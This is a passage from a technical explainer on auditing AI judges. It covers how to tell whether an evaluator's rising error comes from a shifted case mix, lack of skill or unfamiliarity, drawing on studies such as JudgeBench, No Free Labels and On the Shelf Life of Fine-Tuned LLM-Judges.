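
Cai and colleagues' employment example shows the effect of missing information. They trained a model on people in West Virginia, deliberately leaving out education, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The changed-relation term was by far the largest, at 6.3 points. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, it reached 70% in Maryland. For a code reviewer, the missing information might be the discussion that led to a patch, and access to it would help more than practice without it.

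In the worked example, the new-case term is the largest and the least informative about the cause. The 40% error rate on new patches could arise because they are unfamiliar, hard, or both. If practice would cut that rate to 10%, total error would fall from 28% to 16%, but if practice would cut it only to 38%, total error would still be 27.2%. The decomposition is the same in both situations because it uses only verdicts given before the practice. Separating the causes requires an experiment, such as retraining an AI judge on the new cases, as *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* does.

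A large new-case term does not necessarily mean that the evaluator needs new material, because the term includes familiar types of case that are more common in deployment than in the shared mix, as well as entirely new types. In another of Cai and colleagues' tests, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, but also some older people. The new-case term was 5.2 points and the mix term was 2.0. Training a new model on the same data, with older people weighted more heavily, still raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

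### How much depends on the shared distribution

The formula for *s* is a convention, and other formulas would also ensure that every type in the mix occurs in both sets. Cai and colleagues list two alternatives. One takes the smaller of *p* and *q* for each type. The other keeps only types whose two shares are within a chosen ratio of each other, and weights them by *p* + *q*. When the types are few and clear, another option is to use the deployment mix without the new cases. Here, that mix is half routine and half difficult, and the worked example then comes out as follows.

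| Shared distribution | Mix | Changed relation | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *pq*/(*p* + *q*) | 3.9 | 1.8 | 12.4 |
| Smaller of *p* and *q* | 5.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| Deployment mix without new cases | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Only types whose shares differ by less than a factor of two | 20.0 | 5.0 | −7.0 |

In the last row, routine cases fail the test because their share fell from 80% to 30%, so the shared mix contains only difficult patches. Accuracy on new patches is not much lower than on that mix, and accuracy on the routine patches in deployment is far higher, so the new-case term is negative. Cai and colleagues warn that this version depends on an arbitrary threshold, but in their experiments the choice of shared distribution made little difference to the conclusions.

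The third row is the easiest to interpret. Its new-case term is exactly the extra error caused by meeting new patches instead of the known ones. New patches make up 40% of cases and have an error rate 20 points higher, so by this measure they explain 8 of the 18 points, less than half of the rise. The standard formula puts more than two-thirds of the rise in the new-case term. The third row's method is less reliable when cases have many features and no clear types. Validation cases then need weights proportional to *q*/*p*, which become very large where *p* is small, while the weights in the standard formula stay bounded. With such large weights, a few verdicts can determine the result.

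### Choosing the features

Cai and colleagues allow any description of a case to replace the model's inputs, including a few selected features, background information or a neural network's internal representation. This choice can determine which term the error is counted under. They tested this on satellite images with two networks that classified land use, one trained in the ordinary way and the other trained to represent images so that old and recent ones were hard to tell apart, which was supposed to help it handle change.

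| Network | Mix | Changed relation | New cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Trained to make old and recent images look alike | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 7.0 |

Accuracy fell by about the same amount for both networks. The second network's representation had removed much of the visible difference between old and recent images, and its fall in accuracy appeared in the changed-relation term instead.

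An auditor's description of patches can have the same effect. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that even when prompts stay identical, a new model's response style can change how an AI judge's scores relate to true quality. Any resulting errors fall into the changed-relation term if the auditor describes each case only by its task, but many of them move to the new-case term if the description also covers style.

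Missing features are a common source of changed relations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the decomposition to 169 pairs of datasets, mostly census records, in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. In 87.2% of the pairs, a changed relation accounted for over half of the fall. In one pair, a model that predicted income in California lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, but 2.1 when its inputs included how well people spoke English. Liu and colleagues expect strong changes of this kind to be rarer in language and vision, unless the labels are very noisy, because the input usually contains most of what is needed for the right answer.

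An AI judge reads the whole patch, which resembles the language case, but the auditor's spreadsheet of patch lengths and file counts is closer to a census table. A large changed-relation term may therefore only mean that the spreadsheet omits whatever makes some patches harder. Adding features could help, but if every patch from the new model has a distinctive style of comment, a classifier given the comments will identify the new model every time, and all its patches will count as new whether or not the comments mislead anyone. It makes sense to start with features that could plausibly affect the evaluator's errors, choose them before looking at the result, and report how the terms change when style features are added.

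### When the two sets barely overlap

The reviewer at the start of this subject moved from patches of a dozen lines to patches of several hundred. These two sets do not overlap if length is a feature, and Cai and colleagues state that their decomposition is invalid in that case. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of a changed relation has no clear meaning where the sets do not overlap, and proposes a definition that does.

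An auditor can't reliably get around this by fitting a curve to the reviewer's errors on short patches and extending it to long ones, because the curve may be wrong at lengths with no data. The difference between the predicted and actual error would then look like a changed relation. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) identifies the same problem in methods that test a model outside the range of its training data.

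Partial overlap is more common and easier to overlook. *MANDOLINE* (Chen, 2021) notes that reweighting also struggles when cases have very many features, as texts do. One warning sign is a classifier that is nearly always certain which set a case came from. Another is a small effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight of each case. In the worked example, with 1,000 cases in each set, the effective sample size is about 870 for validation and 550 for deployment, which is large enough. If it were 20, the changed-relation term would effectively depend on about 20 verdicts, however many the auditor had collected.

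For text, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses a score from 0 to 0.5 for how well prompts from one set represent another, with 0.5 meaning no difference. A low score suggests little overlap between the sets, although it doesn't measure the evaluator's errors. Where there is little overlap, nearly all the extra error will be counted in the new-case term, so the auditor may as well go straight to an experiment on the new cases.

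### Confidence intervals

The smaller terms can easily be noise. In the worked example, the changed-relation term is 1.8 points. With 1,000 labelled cases in each set, its standard error is also about 1.8 points, even if the mix of types is known exactly, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.7 to 5.3. The auditor would need about 4,000 cases in each set to show that the reviewer had become worse on patches of the same type.

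Cai and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for calculating these intervals. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from each set, with replacement, and recalculates the terms, repeating this several hundred times to see how much each term varies. In the employment example, the changed-relation term was 6.3 points with a standard error of 1.0, so chance is a poor explanation for it. If several patches address the same software issue, the auditor should draw whole issues rather than single patches, since errors on those patches are likely to be correlated.

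### From types of case to single features

A mix term shows that harder patches have become more common, but not whether length, concurrency or something else makes them harder. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, add a second level to answer this. They first divide the features into baseline features, which for patches might be the programming language and the project, and the rest. They then switch from validation data to deployment data in three steps, changing first the mix of baseline features, then the mix of other features given the baseline, and finally the relation between all the features and the outcome. The change in error at each step is one top-level term.

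At the second level, they ask how well a shift in only some of the features would explain the changes in error. For the step that changes the other features, they calculate the change in error separately for each combination of baseline features. The score of a set of features is

1 − (average squared difference between the explained and actual changes) / (average squared actual change).

A score of 1 means that a shift in those features alone reproduces the whole pattern. Each feature then gets a Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds to the score across all the sets it could join. A similar calculation covers the changed relation.

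Feng and colleagues tried this on a model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% on general patients and 53% on those with heart failure, mainly because the mix of patients was different. Nearly every feature differed significantly between the two groups, so comparing averages didn't help to find the cause. The second level identified two diagnoses, one related to drugs or toxic substances and the other to mental illness and substance use in remission. In a second example, the accuracy of a model of public health insurance fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana. Most of that fall came from a change in the relation between the features and the outcome, and income contributed most to that change.

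This method has no shared distribution, so every type of case in deployment must also occur in validation. In the worked example, the auditor would have to remove the new patches first, and could then explain only the rise from 10% to 20% on the known ones. The auditor must also convert any text into a short list of numbers or concepts before applying the method. The method needs a lot of data as well. With 3,750 patients in each group, Feng and colleagues could not establish which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

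Most of the same researchers later replaced the estimates with yes-or-no tests that need fewer cases. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) test whether a changed mix or a changed relation has caused a large loss of accuracy in any sizeable subgroup. The auditor chooses in advance the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss that matter, and Singh and colleagues advise that the subgroup contain at least 100 cases. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) has the narrower aim of finding the fewest features that account for a changed relation.

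In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, which is close to the work of an AI judge, a language model marked online comments as toxic or harmless. It was only 1.3 points less accurate on comments that mentioned women than on the rest. The test still found a subgroup, making up at least 5% of the comments, where a changed mix had reduced accuracy by more than five points. Those comments dealt more often with politics, race and identity. There was no sign of a changed relation.

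They also found a fault in the data. When they moved a model for predicting hospital readmission from one hospital to another, the tests flagged the number of emergency visits for both the mix and the relation. The two hospitals had counted visits differently, and after the researchers corrected this, the loss from a changed mix was no longer significant. Patch length could mislead an auditor in the same way if the count included automatically generated files for one model but not for the other.

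## Testing whether an AI judge lacks the skill

In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the AI judge passed most of a strong model's wrong solutions. It may have lacked the skill to solve the problems. An auditor can test for this by having the judge solve the problems itself, giving it a correct answer, or giving it more reasoning time or tools. Training the judge on new responses tests for unfamiliarity instead.

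### Having the judge solve the problem

In the solver test, the judge first tries to solve each problem without seeing the output it will later mark. The auditor then compares the judge's error rate on problems it solved with its error rate on the rest. If the judge accepts 10% of wrong solutions to problems it solved and 60% of wrong solutions to the others, that points to a capability gap. If the two rates are about equal, the judge's errors probably don't come from being unable to solve the problems. For a code patch, solving the problem means fixing the issue and passing the project's tests.

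Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of judging with solving in *JudgeBench*, a set of 350 pairs of answers to hard questions. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and Tan and colleagues kept only the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Since the same model wrote both answers, style gave judges little help.

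Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A judge got no credit for a pair if it picked a different answer each time, so guessing at random would score about 25%. The table compares these scores with the share of the same questions that each model solved.

| Model | Solving, all | Judging, all | Solving, mathematics | Judging, mathematics | Solving, coding | Judging, coding |
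|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

(The paper gives 63.3% for Llama's solving in mathematics and 67.9% in reasoning, but only the reverse fits the number of questions in each category.)

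Overall, judging accuracy was within about two points of solving accuracy for three models and within seven for Gemini. Tan and colleagues concluded that the two abilities are highly correlated. Part of the correlation may come from the prompt's instruction that judges write their own answer before comparing the two responses.

The totals also obscure large differences in both directions. Gemini solved 21 of the 56 mathematics problems but judged 36 of the pairs correctly, so at least 15 of its correct judgments were on problems it had failed to solve. Guessing would account for about nine of those, so a judge can evidently spot a bad step in a solution it could not have produced.

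Coding was the exception to the overall pattern, because every model solved more problems than it judged correctly. Claude solved 37 of 42 and judged 27 correctly, so it misjudged at least ten pairs of programs for problems it had solved. Tan and colleagues suggest that code is harder to evaluate. One possible reason is that a judge must trace how someone else's program behaves on inputs nobody has listed, whereas a programmer can choose an approach that is easy to get right. An AI judge of code may therefore pass the solver test and still have a capability gap, so it makes sense to test separately whether it can find known bugs.

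Tan and colleagues then built 270 more pairs in the same way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answers, and Claude's judging accuracy fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. The new set had a larger share of knowledge questions, but Claude had scored about the same in every category, so the change in mix explains less than one point of the drop. Unfamiliar style is unlikely to explain the rest, since Claude wrote the answers itself. Claude probably judged worse because it could not reliably answer the new questions. The questions may also have been somewhat harder in general, since GPT-4o scored 53.9% on them, slightly below its 56.6% on the pairs built from its own answers.

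### Comparing solved and unsolved questions

Average scores cannot show whether a judge misgrades the same questions it fails to solve. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that three models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice test of an exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, where examiners expected over 90%. Another model's grades also differed substantially from the examiners'. That difference would fit a lack of skill, but it could equally come from unfamiliarity with how Polish legal exams are marked.

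In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) made the comparison question by question. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200, and three experts marked each response. The researchers removed the 14% of responses on which the experts had no clear consensus, then used five of the models to judge the rest. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each judge and the experts when the judge marked one response at a time.

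| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, expert reference | Unsolved, no reference | Unsolved, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, every judge agreed with the experts less on questions it had failed to answer than on those it had answered, and agreement on the failed questions was close to chance. Yi is a weak example of this difference because its agreement was low on both groups.

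Some of this difference may come from the design. The judges also marked their own responses, and they passed their own wrong responses more often than other models'. A judge's own response is always wrong on a question it failed and right on a question it solved. A preference for its own work therefore produces errors only on the questions it failed, even if its ability to solve a question has no effect on how it judges. Auditors should leave the judge's own responses out of this test.

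Wrong answers to hard questions may also be more convincing, which would mislead even a judge that knew the right answer. To check this, an auditor can compare two judges on the same outputs, using questions that only one of them solved. If each judge does better on the questions that only it solved, question difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

### Giving the judge a correct answer

In the reference-answer test, the judge marks the same outputs again with a correct answer beside them. A large fall in errors, especially on problems the judge couldn't solve, points to a capability gap. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, an expert's answer raised kappa by 0.47 to 0.65 on questions the judge hadn't solved, but by only 0.12 to 0.23 on those it had. GPT-4o then agreed with the experts more on the questions it hadn't solved than on those it had, though the margins of error are wide.

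To find out what made the references useful, Krumdick and colleagues also tried other kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. These results combine all five judges.

| Reference | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Expert's answer | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, which experts had confirmed | 0.61 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Expert's answer with an error added | 0.21 |

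Giving judges an answer to a different question made little difference, so extra text alone doesn't help. A subtly wrong reference answer was worse than none, because it led judges to reject correct responses. Judges who still passed a correct response sometimes did so because they noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it, but usually they had made a mistake, such as claiming that the reference and the response agreed.

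An auditor therefore has to verify the references before running this test. In the 40 questions from the older benchmark, 15 of the original reference answers, all written by GPT-4, were wrong or reached the right result through invalid reasoning. The judge's own answer is a poor substitute for a verified reference. When GPT-4o chose between two responses using its own answer as the reference, its kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had solved but fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others.

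### How a reference can overstate the missing skill

When a judge has the correct answer, much of its work is comparing responses with that answer. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked answers to a graduate economics exam with the verified answer and a worked solution in the prompt. They gave the same verdict on 2,572 of 2,634 responses, or 97.6%. This suggests that the reference left them little to decide, though it doesn't prove that their verdicts were right.

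Giving a judge the reference answer shows how many of its errors the answer can remove, but practice might remove some of the same errors. Suppose a judge passes 50 of 100 wrong solutions on its own and 10 with a reference answer. If 15 of the 40 it now catches contain a units mistake typical of the new model, which the judge could have learned to look for, then lack of skill explains only the other 25.

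A detailed rubric makes this problem worse. *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that a rubric raised the correlation between an AI judge's scores and experts' grades from 0.204 to 0.627 on long financial tasks. A rubric can contain correct results, but it also includes what the experts care about, which the judge might have learned from graded examples. For this test, a plain correct answer is better than a rubric. The auditor can also give the judge the grading conventions without any answers to see how much they help.

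Asking the judge to name the error is a good check on whether it has done more than match final answers. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets for this, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with some law questions. Experts marked or described errors in long solutions and arguments. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling correct from flawed solutions to hard science questions, but much worse at identifying the error, so it reached some of its correct verdicts without finding the flaw.

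Recchia and colleagues also gave a model the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to find the first error. Its answer matched the experts' on 73.8% of the science questions and 92.6% of the mathematics questions. The results suggest that models miss some errors on their own that they can find when given the correct solution. The remaining disagreements aren't all failures, because experts can reasonably differ about where an argument first goes wrong.

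An auditor can also tell the judge which step is wrong without giving the answer. If the judge then explains the error correctly, it had the knowledge but overlooked the step, and practice might teach it where to look. If it still can't explain the error, lack of skill is more likely. The auditor should also point to some sound steps, so that the judge can't pass by inventing a fault every time.

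### Correct answers with invalid methods

A reference that gives only the final answer doesn't help when a solution reaches that answer without justifying it. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied solutions that replace the reasoning a problem is meant to test with a guess, a search or a remembered formula. One model had to identify a thallium salt from the proportion of metal in it. It recalled thallium sulfate, checked that the proportion matched, and stopped without calculating the proportion for other salts.

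Experts with doctoral training labelled 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Ren and colleagues used a panel of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to detect the shortcuts, and no model judged its own solutions. The panel missed 40 of the 103 shortcuts that the experts confirmed and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 legitimate solutions. If a shortcut counts as a bad output, the false acceptance rate was 0.39, the true acceptance rate was 0.83 and the Youden index was 0.44. The panel caught 76% of shortcuts in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry.

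The researchers had already refined the judges' instructions on 180 of the labelled solutions. This corrected some superficial errors, such as excusing a solution because it openly admitted skipping a step. Even so, agreement with the experts was only 75.4%, compared with 71.6% for the original single judge. Ren and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors in physics and chemistry to lack of skill, because catching those shortcuts meant redoing expert work. They attribute others to borderline solutions that the experts also found hard to classify. These may be contested cases.

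Their conclusion that a judge misses shortcuts on problems "beyond its own reach" rests on a study of the disagreements, which is weaker evidence than a solver test on the same problems would be. One of their examples points the other way. A solution claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number equals 23² × 1,867. The judge believed the claim, while the expert did the arithmetic and found the factors. A model that can attempt Olympiad problems can surely divide by 23, so this judge failed to make a check it could have made. Telling it to recalculate such claims, or giving it a calculator, might have been enough.

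### More reasoning time and tools

The third test changes only the judge's reasoning budget or tools. The judge sees no new examples and gets no feedback, so if its errors fall, many of them probably came from a lack of skill under the original conditions. Tan and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, at all three of its reasoning settings on the pairs that GPT-4o wrote.

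| Reasoning setting | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| Medium | 62.3% | 86.7% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 76.6% |
| High | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 80.9% |

In coding, o3-mini went from 35 correct verdicts out of 42 to all 42 when it reasoned for longer. A model that reasons for long enough can therefore do the task that older judges had the most trouble with. Accuracy on knowledge questions rose much less, presumably because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. A search tool would be a better test for those questions.

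Errors that remain at the highest setting are harder to interpret. The judge may lack a fact or be unable to follow the argument, but it may also be unfamiliar with a local convention. More reasoning won't tell it that a company wants a test for every public function if the prompt doesn't mention this. Adding one tool at a time, such as search, a calculator or the ability to run code, can help narrow down the cause. The auditor should check that the judge used the tool before concluding that it didn't help. A tool that reveals the verdict, such as the project's full test suite, turns the experiment into another reference-answer test.

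Longer reasoning can also help a judge overcome unfamiliarity, for example by giving it time to work out an unusual notation from context. The auditor can check this by giving the judge the same extra time on familiar cases of similar difficulty. If accuracy improves about as much on those cases, the judge probably needed the time for the evaluation itself. If it improves only on the new cases, the judge may have used the time to get used to them.

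### Choosing problems that are hard but familiar

A judge can fail to solve a problem because it has rarely seen one like it. For example, the Lojban questions in *FindTheFlaws* asked which of two sentences was grammatical, and judges had to find mistakes in arguments about the answer. A human expert classified 92% of the statements correctly, and all the models did significantly worse. Few people write Lojban, so the models had probably seen little of it in training. Giving them a grammar and a few hundred marked examples might have removed much of the error, but the solver test would have counted that error as lack of skill.

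To avoid mistaking unfamiliarity for lack of skill, the auditor can first give the judge easy problems of the same kind. If the judge handles three-word Lojban sentences but fails on long ones, unfamiliarity with the language doesn't fully explain the failures. For code, the easy problems could be one-line bugs in the same codebase as the difficult patches. A judge that fails even these may not know the codebase, so its failures on harder patches are weak evidence about its skill.

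Another check is to restate a problem the judge failed to solve in familiar terms while keeping the reasoning the same. For example, a bug in a company's own programming language can often be rewritten in Python. If the judge can solve the Python version, the original problem was unfamiliar rather than too hard. If the problem can't be translated faithfully, the auditor can give the judge the documentation and two or three worked examples, and count the problem as unsolved only if the judge still fails.

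The details of the problems should still be new to the judge, because a model can answer a published question from memory without being able to solve others like it. For this reason, Tan and colleagues took their reasoning, mathematics and coding questions from benchmarks designed to avoid material in models' training data. A new competition problem in a standard format is a good choice, unlike a famous problem or a new one in notation the judge has never seen.

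One attempt at each problem is too few. GPT-4o solved each question in JudgeBench on some attempts and failed it on others, so a single attempt would have put many of the questions in the wrong group. With five attempts, an auditor might count a problem as solved if at least four succeed, count it as unsolved if none do, and report the rest separately. Each group also needs enough wrong solutions to mark. With 50 in each, a difference between false acceptance rates of 20% and 40% has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 38 points.

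Even with carefully chosen problems, an auditor cannot rule out that practice would help. On the JudgeBench pairs, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Skywork had trained as a judge scored 53.4%, while the standard model, using a different prompt, scored 40.9%. Training could therefore probably have fixed some of the errors on these difficult questions, and an auditor who had stopped at the solver test would have overestimated the capability gap.

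## Testing whether an AI judge is merely unfamiliar with the cases

The most direct test for distribution mismatch is to train the judge on deployment cases and count the errors that disappear. The auditor trains one copy of the judge on the old model's outputs and another on the new model's, using the same method and the same amount of data. Both copies then grade a fresh set of the new model's outputs. If the first copy gets 35% wrong and the second 31%, unfamiliarity accounts for about four points of the first copy's error rate, and the other 31 are harder to explain.

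### Keeping the test cases fixed

Both copies have to mark the same outputs, because new outputs may be harder as well as unfamiliar. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, illustrates this with a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs. The model learns from European fields and does worse on North American ones. But wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder for any model to find. The researchers therefore used the same test photographs and changed only the training data. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 63.3% when the training data included photographs from the new regions.

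Retraining doesn't always help. The same researchers used records of New York police stops to train models that predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Results differed widely between racial groups and between locations. Training models specifically on the groups or locations with the worst results did not reduce the differences, so unfamiliarity could not explain them. The researchers suspect that the records were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. Errors that remain after retraining can therefore come from the data as well as from a lack of skill.

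*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) describes an early version of the test for language models. Models that decide whether one sentence follows from another often failed when the second sentence ended with a pointless phrase such as "and true is true". After training on 100 such examples, one model recovered more than 90% of the lost accuracy, so the phrase had probably only been unfamiliar. By contrast, training on misspelled sentences hardly improved accuracy on them.

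A set of sentences about numbers gave a misleading result. Training on 100 of them restored all the lost accuracy, but accuracy on the original sentences fell substantially. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples. A few simple rules were enough to score well, because 35% of the examples contained "more than" or "less than" and 95% of those had the same label. An AI judge could find a similar shortcut if nearly all the bad patches in its training set came from one project. The auditor should therefore also test both copies on old outputs, and look for shortcuts if accuracy there drops sharply.

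### Training judges on weaker and stronger models' answers

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* applies the retraining test to AI judges. The researchers collected models' answers to problems from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 competition-style mathematics problems with known solutions. They divided the models into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and a strong group, which solved 42–50%. The weak models were also older, so the split simulates a change from one generation of models to the next.

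Each case was a pair of answers to the same problem, one right and one wrong, both by the same model. The weak and strong sets covered the same problems, with 70,000 pairs in each training set and 2,500 in each test set. The researchers trained three base models as judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. None trained on its own answers.

GPT-4o, the teacher, wrote several verdicts with explanations for each pair, and the researchers used the known solutions to sort the verdicts into right and wrong. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate the right verdicts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to make right verdicts more likely than wrong ones. The third method combines SFT and DPO.

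As in JudgeBench, a judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the right answer in both orders. The table shows the results for Mistral Small 24B, trained with DPO and tested on problems not in its training data.

| Judge | Weak models' answers | Strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.75% | 38.03% |
| Trained on weak models' answers | 68.56% | 65.36% |
| Trained on strong models' answers | 66.30% | 69.73% |

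On strong answers, the strong-trained judge scored 4.4 points higher than the weak-trained one. (The paper's text gives this gain as 7.6 points, which doesn't match its own table. In the table, 7.6 points is the gain for Ministral 8B with the combined method.)

Some of the 4.4 points may have come from strong answers being better training material in general. If so, the strong-trained judge should also have an advantage on weak answers, but it scored 2.3 points lower there than the weak-trained judge. Averaging the two differences cancels out any general advantage of one training set:

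cost of mismatch = ½ × [(69.73 − 65.36) + (68.56 − 66.30)] ≈ 3.3 points.

The two trained judges were about equally accurate on weak and strong answers, averaging 67.4% and 67.5%. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that judges miss far more of strong models' errors. One possible reason is that the researchers kept a problem for a given model only if the model got it both right and wrong at least once in 20 attempts, which removed many of the easiest and hardest problems. Another is that the judges saw a right answer beside every wrong one, so they could look for a mistake where the two diverged.

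The same calculation gives similar results for the other judges. All figures are in percentage points and apply to new problems.

| Base model | Training | Cost of mismatch | Extra difficulty of strong answers | Error left on strong answers after matched training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 1.1 | 3.0 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 3.4 | 2.1 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | both | 2.4 | 0.8 | 40.7 |
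| Ministral 8B | SFT | 2.7 | 1.4 | 56.1 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | 1.8 | −0.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral 8B | both | 2.8 | 0.7 | 39.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | SFT | 1.4 | −0.5 | 52.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | DPO | 3.3 | −0.1 | 30.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | both | 4.4 | 1.8 | 28.9 |

With 2,500 pairs per test set, each mismatch figure has a margin of error of about two points, but the figure was positive in all nine rows. It was also positive in all six combinations that the researchers tried on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where it ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 points. The effect of mismatch therefore seems real but small in these experiments.

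An auditor with only one judge to test should repeat the training several times, because chance differences between training runs can be large. *WILDS* reports that one medical-image model's accuracy on images from a new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across repeated training runs.

### What the remaining error means

After training on strong answers, the Mistral judge still got about 30% of them wrong, roughly nine times the error due to mismatch. This is an upper limit on its capability gap, because a better training method might reduce the error further. On the same pairs, the error was 52% after SFT alone and 29% after the combined method, so an auditor who tried only SFT would have overstated the gap by more than 20 points. The solver test can help show how much of the remaining error reflects a lack of skill.

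The measured mismatch also depends on the judge's starting point. The untrained Mistral model scored 38.0% on strong answers, and training on such answers raised this by 31.7 points, all of which counts as distribution mismatch by definition. But a judge trained only on weak answers scored 65.4% on the strong ones, so 27.3 of the 31.7 points came without training on strong models' answers. Most of the improvement must have come from something more general than familiarity with the new answers.

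The judge may have learned new ways to check a solution, since its training included GPT-4o's explanations. It may also have become more consistent when the order of the answers changes. A judge that always chooses the first answer scores zero under this rule, even though it is right half the time in either order. Breaking that habit would raise its score without teaching it any mathematics. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that a small model trained as a judge had an inconsistency score of 0.245, compared with 0.530 for its base model. But according to *JudgePanel* (2026), most specially trained judges still favour answers in a particular position. It therefore makes sense to report how often a judge's verdict changes with the order, before and after training.

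Another possibility is that the base model already had much of the skill and training brought it out. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) used just 160 prompts to improve how well two base models evaluated their own answers. An auditor can investigate this by training separate copies of the base model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. If 100 examples produce most of the improvement, the model probably had the skill already or has found a shortcut. If accuracy is still rising at 10,000, the model is more likely to be learning a new skill.

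The retraining test can also make memory look like familiarity. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* tested each judge on new answers to problems from its training set. The strong-trained Mistral judge scored 79.1% on these, 9.4 points more than on new problems. The untrained model scored about the same on both sets, 37.7% and 38.0%, so the gap wasn't due to one set being easier. The trained judge may have remembered the correct answers.

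If an auditor trained a judge on some of a new model's outputs and tested it on other outputs for the same tasks, accuracy in this experiment would seem to rise from 65.4% to 79.1%, a gain of 13.8 points instead of 4.4. To avoid this, the auditor should keep all outputs for a task in the same set, either training or test. The higher figure is relevant only if the judge will be used to mark the same tasks, as it might be for a fixed benchmark.

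### Updating an existing judge

Training a judge from scratch is expensive, so an auditor might prefer to train the existing one further. The researchers tried this continual training with DPO. They took judges trained for three passes over the weak answers and trained them for one pass over the strong answers, using two values of β, a setting that limits how far training can move the judge from its starting point. A higher β allows less change. The table shows accuracy on strong models' answers to new problems.

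| Base model | Weak answers only | Updated, β = 0.1 | Updated, β = 1.0 | Strong answers from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.94% | 38.41% | 37.22% | 40.91% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.86% | 53.13% | 54.84% | 59.15% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 65.36% | 62.37% | 66.08% | 69.73% |

The update gave Llama at least about half the benefit of training from scratch, depending on β. Ministral gained nothing, and Mistral Small gained 0.7 points at best and lost three at worst. The paper's text describes the advantage of training from scratch as approaching zero for these two models when β is 1.0, but its table still shows an advantage of about four points for each on new problems.

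An auditor who had only updated the Ministral judge might have blamed its errors on a lack of skill, even though training it from scratch on the same kind of answers raised its accuracy by 4.3 points. After a failed update, an auditor should try other settings and, if possible, train a new copy before concluding that the judge lacks skill. The updated judges also had only one pass through the strong answers, so longer training might have helped them more.

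### Earlier results from reward models

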